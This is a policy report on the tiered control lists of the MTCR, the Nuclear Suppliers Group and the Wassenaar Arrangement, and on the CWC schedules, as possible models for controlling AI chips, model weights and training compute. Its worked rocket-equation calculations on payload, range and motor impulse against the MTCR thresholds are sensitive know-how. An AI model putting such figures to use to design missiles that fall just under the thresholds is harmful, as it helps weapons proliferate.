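# Tiered export control lists of the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement as templates for AI

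## What control lists are and what the three regimes list

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission, called an export licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A control list names the items that need a licence. Many entries on national control lists come from groups of supplier states that agreed to restrict the same items, so that a buyer refused by one country could not order from another. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and drones, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons-related uses. (A fourth group, the Australia Group, handles chemical and biological items.) Members of the MTCR, the NSG and Wassenaar divide their lists into tiers, and each tier has its own rule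 for licensing, conditions or reporting.

Governments have begun to put AI hardware on control lists, and there are older structures they could copy. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty with three "schedules" of chemicals. Another is the tiers of the supplier groups, which work quite differently.

### From list entry to licence

A list entry is mostly a set of technical parameters. Entries include performance figures so that only the items most useful for weapons need a licence and other trade can continue undisturbed, according to *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a training course from nonproliferation-elearning.eu.

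According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European Union's list includes, for example, integrated circuits with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. TPP is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, so a chip that peaks at 375 trillion 16-bit operations per second just meets the threshold. Since 20 November 2026 the list has also included data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000, if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic silicon. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 on 800 square millimetres has a density of 6.0 and needs a licence, but with the same TPP on 850 square millimetres its density would be about 5.6, below the threshold.

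The exporter does this comparison first. If the product matches an entry, the exporter applies to the national licensing authority, giving details of the item, the recipient and the intended use. For low-risk destinations, a standing authorisation can replace individual applications. The EU has one for eligible shipments to Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and a few other countries.

Officials then weigh the application. For missile technology the MTCR Guidelines contain six factors for them to consider:

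- concern about the spread of weapons of mass destruction
- the capabilities and aims of the recipient's missile and space programmes
- how much the transfer would add to a delivery system
- the likely end use, including any assurances about it
- relevant multilateral agreements
- the risk that terrorists get hold of the item

If the item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the exporting government also needs promises from the recipient's government. The recipient promises to use the item only for the stated purpose, and not to modify it, copy it, or pass on the item or any copies without consent. The authority then grants or refuses the licence. An unlisted item can still need a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be headed for a weapons programme.

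### Political agreement, national law

None of the three lists is based on a treaty. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, describe the groups as informal, with guidelines and lists that members adopt by consensus and that bind them politically but not legally. The NSG describes itself in much the same way in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a circular from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activities. NSG governments commit to apply the guidelines through their own legislation and decide on licence applications nationally.

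A list entry becomes law in two steps. Members agree on the wording, then each writes it into its own rules. In the EU, the European Commission updates a common list, Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and the authorities of each member state issue the licences. Norway, which is outside the EU, adopts the same entries in its own List II, as Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains. The second step takes time. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updates to the lists at a meeting of 3–4 December 2025, and the EU's new Annex I took effect more than eleven months later.

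In all three regimes, the exporting state decides whether to grant a licence. The NSG takes no collective decisions on licences and has no mechanism for limiting supply. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse a similar sale. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, no MTCR member can veto another's exports. Two members can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same list entry and the same buyer, and both remain in good standing. Other members can complain, but there is no court or tribunal to hear the complaint.

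UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, legally requires every state to keep effective controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. Many states outside the groups rely on the groups' lists to meet this requirement. But the resolution does not cover conventional arms, so most of Wassenaar's list lacks this legal support, and a list of AI chips would probably lack it too.

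### Three groups and their tiers

The NSG is the oldest of the three. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, showing that a state could misuse nuclear technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London the following year. Sources therefore differ on the founding date. Brockmann and Héau give 1974, but the group celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. The group published guidelines in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991. It now has 48 member governments, including Russia and China.

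The first NSG list, the trigger list, covers items "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. It is called the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspection) in the receiving country. The NSG added the second list, which covers dual-use items, in 1992, after it emerged that Iraq, a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had bought unlisted industrial equipment and used it to build trigger-list items. The IAEA circular describes this case without naming Iraq.

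The G7 countries formed the MTCR in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now covers all unmanned delivery systems for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It has 35 members, including Russia but not China, and India was the latest to join, in 2016. The MTCR has one list, the Annex, which is divided into two categories. Category I contains complete systems that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, along with their major subsystems and the facilities to produce them. Category II contains everything else on the Annex, from smaller missiles to propellants and specialised materials.

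Wassenaar replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western states had restricted sales to the Eastern bloc during the Cold War. COCOM's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to dissolve it because its East–West focus was no longer relevant. Thirty-three states, including Russia, founded the new arrangement in 1996. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page now lists 42 members, again without China. Their stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, which is vaguer than stopping the spread of a particular weapon. Their lists are correspondingly broad. The Munitions List has 22 main entries, and the Dual-Use List has nine categories, of which Electronics and Computers are the natural ones for AI hardware. Two annexes, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, cover the dual-use items that concern members most. The remainder is usually called the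 Basic List.

| Tier | What defines it | What it requires of the exporting government |
|---|---|---|
| MTCR Category I | Complete unmanned systems above the payload and range threshold, major subsystems, production facilities | Strong presumption of denial: refusal is the expected answer and approval a rare exception. No transfers of production facilities |
| MTCR Category II | Everything else on the Annex | Case-by-case review, with no expected answer, unless the government judges that the item is for delivering weapons of mass destruction; then a strong presumption of denial |
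| NSG trigger list | Especially designed or prepared for processing, using or producing special fissionable material | Formal assurances from the recipient government; for non-nuclear-weapon states, IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities |
| NSG dual-use list | Has non-nuclear uses but could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded fuel cycle | A licence; notice to other members of refusals; consultation before approving what another member refused |
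| Wassenaar Munitions List | Specially designed for military use | A licence; regular reports on transfers of the main weapon types |
| Wassenaar Basic List | On the Dual-Use List but in neither annex | A licence; the lightest reporting duties |
| Wassenaar Sensitive List | Dual-use items that members judge key to advanced military capabilities | A licence; heavier reporting, including notice after approving a sale that another member refused |
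| Wassenaar Very Sensitive List | The most critical of the sensitive items | The same reporting, plus "extreme vigilance" in licensing |

The three regimes sort items by different criteria. The MTCR's top tier is based mainly on the performance of a finished weapon, the NSG's trigger list on the purpose for which an item was designed, and Wassenaar's annexes on a judgement about military importance. Anyone borrowing from the lists could use one criterion without the others.

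### The chemical schedules as a benchmark

The CWC bans chemical weapons outright and uses its schedules to regulate the civilian chemical industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, gives the criteria for scheduling a chemical in its *Annex on Chemicals*. These criteria are based mostly on how directly the chemical leads to a weapon and how much legitimate industry uses it.

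Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or have a high potential to be, and that have little or no permitted use. Nerve agents are the standard example. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or help to make them, but that industry may produce in bulk. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is in Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers need large amounts of it. The schedules do not define what counts as a chemical weapon, so making a toxic chemical for use as a weapon is illegal even if no schedule lists it.

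A state may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (such as testing gas masks). The main production site is a "single small-scale facility" approved by the state. The treaty text, as reproduced by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), limits each reaction vessel there to 100 litres and the combined volume of vessels larger than 5 litres to 500 litres. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site lists the exceptions. One other facility may produce up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and other approved facilities may each produce up to 10 kg a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to be declared and is not subject to routine verification.

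Trade in Schedule 1 chemicals is restricted just as tightly. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, a state may send them only to another party to the Convention and only for the permitted purposes, and the recipient may not send them on to a third state. A state may have no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time.

Schedules 2 and 3 have no cap on production. Companies declare what they make, and inspectors visit the larger plants. NACWC's *Thresholds* lists the Schedule 2 inspection threshold as 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical, and the declaration threshold as a tenth of that. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also requires governments to report yearly national totals for Schedule 2, with imports and exports broken down by country. For Schedule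 3, the declaration threshold is 30 tonnes a year, according to the British guidance notes *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), and the inspection threshold is 200 tonnes. Since 2000, parties have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other. They may export Schedule 3 chemicals to a state outside the treaty if that state certifies the end use.

Governments must declare even sites that make only unscheduled organic chemicals, if they synthesise more than 200 tonnes of them in a year. The threshold for inspecting a Schedule 3 plant is two million times the one below which a laboratory is exempt.

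The American rules, as given in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, subject every declared facility in Schedule 1, the top tier, to routine inspection regardless of quantity. They also describe challenge inspections, which can take place at any location, declared or not, under any party's jurisdiction.

### Transfers abroad and production at home

None of the supplier groups limits the weapons its members build for themselves, and none employs inspectors. The MTCR Guidelines apply to transfers "beyond the Government's jurisdiction or control" and state that they are not designed to impede national space programmes. A member may build any number of long-range missiles for its own use, because the presumption of denial applies only to exports. The NSG's members include all five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and its guidelines do not restrict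 their arsenals. The MTCR and the NSG have no secretariat, and Wassenaar has a small one in Vienna.

The CWC differs mainly in that it limits and inspects production inside each member's territory, as well as setting trade rules.

The NSG's safeguards condition is an export rule that also governs some of what the buying state does at home. A state that wants to import a reactor must let IAEA inspectors into all its nuclear facilities. The condition works only while the buyer needs something that the suppliers control, so a state that can make everything itself has no reason to accept it.

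This limitation is serious for AI because some of the states with the most advanced developers also supply the hardware. A control on transfers can slow a country that has to import its chips, but it doesn't restrict a company that buys chips and trains a model in its home country.

### What an AI list could contain

The candidates for an AI control list differ in how easily export controls can cover them. The most familiar is the AI chip, a processor built to do very many simple calculations at once. Another is the equipment used to make chips, such as the lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. A cluster is a large number of chips wired together, usually in a data centre, to work on one task. A training run is the computation in which a cluster turns data into a model, and the model's weights are the resulting numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights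 and enough chips can run the model.

The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips exactly at the EU's threshold of 6,000 TPP would need about a month to perform that many operations at their theoretical peak, and real training runs fall well short of the peak. A list could set a threshold in TPP, which measures how fast a chip can work, or in training compute, which measures how much work all the chips did.

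Chips and chip-making equipment are ordinary goods that pass through customs, and both are already on the EU's list, although the National Law Review explains that the new entries for them rest on commitments EU member states accepted outside the groups' consensus decisions. Clusters are harder to control because a builder usually assembles one on site from imported parts, and a foreign customer can then rent it over the internet without any hardware moving. Export law has long applied to software and technical data, so a licence requirement for weights is easy to write, but weights are a file, and a copy can leave the country without passing a customs officer. A training run is an activity, and nothing need cross a border while it goes on. To restrict one directly, a government would need a limit on production, like the one the CWC places on Schedule 1 chemicals.

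## Setting one performance threshold for a complete system

Category I, the top tier of the MTCR, covers complete delivery systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. An AI list could set a similar threshold for complete models. MTCR members have applied theirs since 1987, long enough to show where such a threshold works and where it fails.

### Why 500 kg and 300 km

Several events in the 1970s and 1980s worried the US government. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions Iraq's attempt to acquire rocket stages in 1979, India's launch of a satellite rocket in 1980 and Soviet sales of Scud ballistic missiles throughout the Middle East. In late 1982 the United States began working towards an agreement with its G7 partners. Richard Speier, then a Defense Department official, took part in the talks and described them in *The Missile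 Technology Control Regime* (1995).

According to Speier's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense*, the MTCR's negotiators set the payload threshold at 500 kg because that is the mass of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon. They set the range threshold at 300 km because that is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where they thought a nuclear war likely. The Canadian government gave much the same reasons in 1987, according to Ozga's *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (1994). Canada expected new nuclear states to build heavy, crude bombs at first. It also called 300 km a convenient and achievable figure for export controls, so the choice partly reflected what governments could agree on.

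Speier pointed out in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (1997) that the threshold was low enough to include the Scud. Some wanted it lower. In May 1989 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, favoured 200 kg and 150 km, though the Soviet Union was not yet a member of the MTCR. A year later a British minister told Parliament that there were no plans to lower the figures (Hansard, 1990). They are still 500 kg and 300 km in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024).

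A simple number also gave diplomats something to bargain over. Spector describes in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (2018) how several Eastern European states destroyed their Category I missiles, and how South Korea agreed with the United States in 2001 to keep the range of its missiles under 300 km for a time. He adds that outside events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, helped nearly all of these efforts.

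### What counts as payload and range

The July 1994 edition of the Annex, which accompanies the MTCR's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993), uses both words without defining them. The current edition defines each at length.

Payload is the total mass that the system can carry or deliver, excluding what it uses to maintain flight. For a ballistic missile whose warhead stays attached, payload includes the warhead, the fuzing and arming mechanisms, any removable decoys, and the supports that can be removed without weakening the missile. A missile with a 460 kg warhead and 50 kg of such supports and mechanisms therefore has a payload of 510 kg. For a satellite launcher, payload includes the spacecraft and the adapter that joins it to the rocket.

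Range is the greatest distance the system can travel in stable flight, measured over the Earth's surface, with full tanks and no wind. For a rocket, officials assume the trajectory that takes it furthest. For a drone or cruise missile, they assume a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. They ignore operational restrictions and the reach of data links, so a drone that can fly 900 km has a range of 900 km even if its operator loses contact after 200 km.

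### Judging a missile by the best it could do

A missile flies further with a lighter payload, but an advertisement usually gives its range for only one payload. The Annex therefore requires governments to take account of the ability to trade range against payload.

Take a single-stage missile that weighs 1,000 kg empty and holds 2,000 kg of propellant, which leaves the nozzle at 2,300 metres per second. With a load of P kg, the standard rocket equation gives its speed in metres per second when the propellant runs out:

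v = 2,300 × ln((3,000 + P) / (1,000 + P))

A missile with a short burn, flying over flat ground without air resistance, has a maximum range of v²/g, where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A real missile would have a somewhat shorter range but follow the same pattern.

| Load | Speed at burnout | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 1,594 m/s | 259 km |
| 800 kg | 1,719 m/s | 301 km |
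| 500 kg | 1,949 m/s | 387 km |
| 300 kg | 2,143 m/s | 468 km |

A missile that can carry 500 kg for 387 km belongs in Category I, however its manufacturer describes it. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same missile as carrying 1,000 kg for 259 km, which is below the range threshold, or 300 kg for 468 km, which is below the payload threshold. Because range falls as load rises, an official can classify the missile by calculating how far it would go with exactly 500 kg.

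The US government's guide for licensing officers, the MTCR *Annex Handbook* (2017), warns that a missile's inherent capability can differ a good deal from its maker's specifications. A buyer can also change the amount of propellant or modify the missile in other ways. The Annex has no formula for any of this. Each government does its own calculation, and the results can differ.

### Lighter warheads

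After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for several of its missiles. Such a warhead can weigh much less than a crude nuclear bomb, so the 500 kg figure was no longer a good guide to which missiles were dangerous.

In 1992 and 1993, MTCR members widened the regime's aim from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction. They added Item 19 to Category II, so that any complete system with a range of at least 300 km needs a licence, whatever its payload. They also extended the strong presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, that the exporting government judges is intended to deliver such weapons.

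Before these changes, no entry covered, as a complete system, a rocket that could carry 200 kg for 350 km but could not carry 500 kg for 300 km. Since then, exporting one has required a licence. The government decides each application case by case, but should refuse if there is persuasive evidence that the buyer wants the rocket to deliver, say, nerve agents.

The members did not change the main threshold. Ozga noted at the time that tighter controls would probably have to cover smaller missiles, which members regularly sold to outsiders. The intent rule avoids restricting all of those sales, but it is harder to apply than a limit on range, which engineers can calculate. Governments have to judge a buyer's intentions from intelligence, and two governments may interpret the same evidence differently.

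### Satellite launchers and interceptors

Item 1 of the Annex lists both ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7,800 metres per second, more than four times the speed the missile in the table needs to reach 300 km. A rocket that can put even a small satellite into orbit could therefore usually carry a much heavier load a few hundred kilometres. The *Annex Handbook* gives this example, and says the critical differences between launchers and ballistic missiles are their payloads and intended use. A launcher can serve as a missile if it is given a warhead and different guidance software.

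The MTCR Guidelines make an allowance for national space programmes only if they could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. Nearly any launcher could contribute, so this condition leaves members much room to disagree. In 1989 three founding members, France, the US and Britain, disagreed over France's plan to transfer technology for its Viking rocket motor to Brazil. The US State Department protested, and American officials pointed out that Brazil had developed military rockets from its civilian programme before. The French embassy replied that the agreement allowed such transfers under certain circumstances and that France would insist on safeguards. British officials accused France of deliberately reading the rules loosely.

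Russia's sale of rocket engines and their production technology to India went further. Under threat of US sanctions, Russia agreed in July 1993 to stop transferring the technology. In return, it received a share in the space station project and permission to launch satellites with American components. According to Speier, who relies on public reports, the transfers continued for another six weeks and were 60 to 80 per cent complete when they ended.

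Missile defence raises the same difficulty. Speier wrote in 2007 that the American SM-3 interceptor slightly exceeded the threshold and that Israel's Arrow clearly did, although both exist to shoot down other missiles. Interceptors were included because several countries had built offensive missiles from the Soviet SA-2, an air-defence rocket. Since the threshold depends on what a rocket can do, it covers some exports that members want to make, and they then have to argue for exceptions.

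### Missiles built to fit under the line

Once a threshold is public, manufacturers can design products to fall just below it. Russia's state arms exporter has advertised the Iskander-E, the export version of a ballistic missile, with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. Analysts usually credit the version in Russian service with about 500 km. If the advertised figures are the Iskander-E's true limits, the trade-off rule makes no difference, because the missile would go less than 280 km with 500 kg aboard. It also falls outside Item 19, which begins at 300 km. If only an operating restriction keeps it under 300 km, the restriction doesn't count under the current definition of range.

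France and the United Kingdom sold the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile, the Black Shaheen, whose range they put at less than 300 km. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2020), they had calculated the range at sea level. The United States calculated it at altitude, where the air is thinner, got more than 400 km, and considered the sale a violation. In 2002, after the sale had gone through under the sellers' method, MTCR members agreed on a standard way to calculate the range of cruise missiles.

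### Training compute as the equivalent for AI

For AI, the complete system is a trained model, and the obvious candidate for a threshold is training compute. A developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training begins. For a standard language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). An inspector could check this estimate against the number of chips in the cluster and how long they ran.

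The threshold for AI could be set on training compute, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The largest runs cost so much that only a few companies would need licences, and governments wouldn't have to agree on how to test for dangerous abilities.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American exports of dual-use goods, has written a rule like this. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule.

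The 10^26 FLOP threshold has a weaker basis than the MTCR's 500 kg, which is the weight of a known object, because nobody has shown that a model becomes able to do some particular harm at 10^26 FLOP. The US government had used the number in an executive order of October 2023, when it was somewhat above the estimated compute of any model then released. The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The MTCR did something similar with Item 19. Both added a separate entry for smaller systems that could be dangerous and left the general threshold unchanged.

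AI developers could design a model to fit under the threshold more easily than missile makers can design a missile to do so. If the developer in the example cut its training data from 17 trillion tokens to 16 trillion, the total would drop to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would probably be almost as good.

The larger problem is that a model can improve after its main training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) and giving a model access to tools. They found that most of these techniques improved performance on the relevant test more than five times as much training compute would have, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore match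 one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 on some tasks. A careful regulator would add the extra training to the official total, but this hardly changes it.

Computation at the time of use has a similar effect. A model can work through a problem at length, or try it many times and pick the best answer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated that for some tasks a developer could cut training computation roughly tenfold by increasing the computation for each use ten to a hundred times.

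This is the same problem as the trade-off between a missile's range and payload, and a regulator could copy the MTCR's solution by judging a model on the best performance anyone could get from it. But an engineer can calculate a missile's trade-off from its mass and fuel before the sale. Nobody can yet calculate how much a model will gain from later training, and the buyer can apply techniques invented after the export. An official would have to rely on tests, which can show how a model performed under the conditions tried but can't establish an upper limit.

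US launcher policy from 1972 suggests a different approach. As Ozga describes, the United States banned the export of launcher technology but offered to launch other countries' satellites at cost. A company that keeps its model's weights and sells access over the internet does something similar. It can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off, which the seller of a rocket or a file of weights can't do.

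### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall per year. The 95 per cent confidence interval was five to fourteen months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the fall was about 4-fold per year.

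If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 / r³ FLOP in three years. The last column of the table shows how many chips exactly at the EU's threshold of 6,000 TPP could do that work in a month at their theoretical peak. Today it would take about 100,000 such chips.

| Fall per year | Fall over three years | Compute needed in three years | Chips for one month |
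|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 17,000 |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3,700 |
| 4-fold | 64-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,600 |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 460 |

Doubling the yearly rate from 3-fold to 6-fold makes an eightfold difference after three years. Only a large company or a government could afford the cluster at the slower rate, but many universities could at the faster one.

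These rates are uncertain for reasons beyond statistical error. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retested many known improvements and found that much of the gain appeared only at large scale, so small models had improved far more slowly. If this holds, a single yearly rate will be wrong for most models and may overstate how quickly a small laboratory can catch up.

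Even at the slowest of these rates, a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would no longer cover the capability it was set for after a year, because a model with that capability would need only about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but at 3-fold a year it would fall below the EU's present 10^25 in just over two years, and the licensing office would have to deal with many more developers. They could also leave it unchanged and accept that it covers only the largest new models. That would still help them examine new capabilities when they first appear, before models that need less compute can match them, but it would not stop anyone from acquiring an older capability for long. The MTCR's members have never faced this choice, because the distance between two countries stays the same and a first nuclear bomb is still heavy.

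## Working back from the system threshold to components

A country that cannot import a complete missile can try to buy the parts and assemble one. Most of the MTCR Annex therefore deals with parts, materials and machines. Item 1 contains the threshold of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range, and many later entries refer back to it. A rocket stage, for example, belongs in Category I if it is usable in a system that meets the threshold. Governments could write an AI list the same way, starting from a training run of a given size and working out which chips and network equipment it needs.

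### The major subsystems in Item 2

Item 2, the part of Category I for major subsystems, covers:

- individual rocket stages, whatever their size
- re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect a warhead from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere, with their heat shields and electronics
- rocket motors and engines with a total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds (N·s)
- guidance sets with an error of no more than 3.33 per cent of the range
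- equipment that steers a rocket by deflecting its exhaust
- mechanisms that arm and fire the warhead

It also covers factories and tooling specially designed to make these things.

Some of the subsystems have harmless counterparts. Ships, aircraft and some land vehicles also carry guidance systems, according to the US government's MTCR *Annex Handbook*. An exporting government may therefore treat a guidance set as Category II if its maker designed it for manned aircraft or for missiles with a range under 300 km. The buyer must state the end use and order a quantity that suits it. Re-entry vehicles for non-weapon payloads qualify for a similar exception.

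A missile that only just meets the threshold doesn't need everything in Item 2. According to the handbook, a simple steel skin can absorb the heat of re-entry if the range is below about 1,000 km. Controls on composite heat shields mainly hinder countries that want missiles with ranges well beyond 300 km.

### How much impulse the missile needs

A motor's total impulse is its thrust multiplied by its burn time, which equals the mass of the propellant multiplied by the speed of the exhaust. The handbook estimates that a solid motor needs about 400 kg of propellant to reach the Category I limit if the exhaust leaves at 2,750 metres per second. *Complete Subsystems*, a chapter of an older edition, gives 450 kg, which implies an exhaust speed of about 2,440 metres per second. Because the limit is on impulse rather than size, it also covers a smaller motor that reaches the same impulse with better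 propellant.

The Annex doesn't explain why the limit is 1.1 million N·s, but the rocket equation shows how it compares with what a missile at the threshold needs. Under the simplified conditions of the earlier range table, a missile has to reach about 1,716 metres per second to travel 300 km. Let c be the exhaust speed and s the empty mass of the rocket, without its payload, as a fraction of the propellant mass. The propellant needed to carry 500 kg is then

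m = 500 × (R − 1) / (1 − s × (R − 1)), where R = e^(1,716 / c)

and the total impulse is m × c.

| Exhaust speed | Empty mass as share of propellant | Propellant | Total impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,750 m/s | 20% | 524 kg | 1.44 million N·s |
| 2,300 m/s | 20% | 712 kg | 1.64 million N·s |
| 2,750 m/s | 50% | 764 kg | 2.10 million N·s |
| 2,300 m/s | 50% | 1,243 kg | 2.86 million N·s |

A real missile would probably need somewhat more impulse, so a single motor at the Category I limit provides at most about three quarters of what it needs. With the inputs in the first row, that motor would carry 500 kg only about 210 km. The limit is low enough to include motors that could power such a missile only in pairs or as one of two stages.

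Item 20, in Category II, covers the next band of motors, from 841,000 to 1.1 million N·s. With the same inputs, a motor at the bottom of this band could carry about 290 kg for 300 km. That makes it suitable for the lighter missiles that members added as Item 19.

Motors below the band reach neither limit, but a builder can combine them. Two motors of 720,000 N·s each would supply the 1.44 million in the first row. If the extra casing and connecting structure raised the empty mass to 30 per cent of the propellant, the builder would need two motors of about 805,000 N·s each, still below the band. According to the handbook, a cluster of small motors can replace a large one, though less effectively for the same total mass. Once the builder assembles the cluster into a stage, the entry for stages covers it, because that entry has no minimum impulse.

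Impulse is a poorer measure for liquid-fuelled engines because they burn for longer if they have bigger tanks. *Other Complete Subsystems*, also from the older handbook, describes a small engine for steering spacecraft that produces 440 newtons for up to 2,000 seconds. Its total impulse is 880,000 N·s, enough for Item 20, but 440 newtons can lift only about 45 kg. The current Annex uses the impulse of the whole propulsion system for which the engine is intended. Governments may also treat satellite engines with a thrust of up to 1,000 newtons as Category II, again with conditions on end use and quantity.

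### How accurate the guidance has to be

A guidance set measures a missile's position and speed and sends commands that correct its path. The Annex measures accuracy by the radius around the target within which half the payloads land. For a guidance set to be in Category I, this radius must be no more than 3.33 per cent of the missile's range, or 10 km at a range of 300 km.

Item 9, in Category II, covers the instruments inside. One entry covers accelerometers designed for navigation or guidance if, over a year, their zero reading drifts by less than 1,250 millionths of g and their scale by less than 1,250 parts per million. If a missile's motor burns for 60 seconds, an accelerometer at both limits would misjudge the missile's final speed by about 2.3 metres per second. At this range, each metre per second of error moves the point of impact by about 350 metres, so the missile would miss by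 roughly 0.8 km.

This error is less than a tenth of the 10 km limit for a Category I guidance set. An accelerometer too inaccurate to be controlled under this entry could therefore be accurate enough for such a set, judging by this source of error alone. The component limits don't follow strictly from the system limit. Deriving them strictly would extend controls to many cheaper instruments with civilian uses, and the Annex already exempts accelerometers specially designed for drilling wells.

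Members adjust these component figures without changing the main threshold. At their 2019 meeting in Auckland, they changed the accuracy parameters for guidance and navigation (Murphy, 2019). The figures here come from the March 2024 edition, which was still the basis for the EU's list in November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

### What ties a part to a missile

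Many parts can be used in missiles or in other products. The MTCR Annex has three standard phrases for how closely a part must be connected with missiles to be controlled.

"Usable in" is the broadest term. It covers any part suitable for the purpose, even if nobody designed or adapted it for that. The Annex's example is a military-specification memory circuit, which could work in a guidance system.

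"Designed or modified" means that someone gave the part properties that fit it for a particular application, though it may have other uses. A titanium-coated pump designed for a missile qualifies even if a chemical plant could also use it for corrosive fluids.

"Specially designed" is much narrower, because the part must have no other function or use. A machine that can make both rocket nozzles and pipe fittings is not specially designed for making nozzles.

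Category II entries combine these phrases with performance figures in different ways.

| Category II entry | Performance figure | Connection with missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Casings and nozzles for solid motors | None | Usable in a motor covered by Item 2 or Item 20 |
| Ammonium perchlorate, which supplies oxygen in solid propellant | None | Usable in solid rocket motors |
| Liquid propellant tanks | None | Specially designed for listed propellants, or others used in Item 1 rockets |
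| Batch mixers for propellant | At least 110 litres, with vacuum mixing, temperature control and an off-centre shaft | None |
| Test stands | For thrust above 68,000 newtons, or able to measure thrust along three axes at once | Usable for missiles with a 300 km range or their listed subsystems |
| Computers | Works from below −45 °C to above 55 °C, or is ruggedised or radiation-hardened | Designed or modified for use in an Item 1 system |

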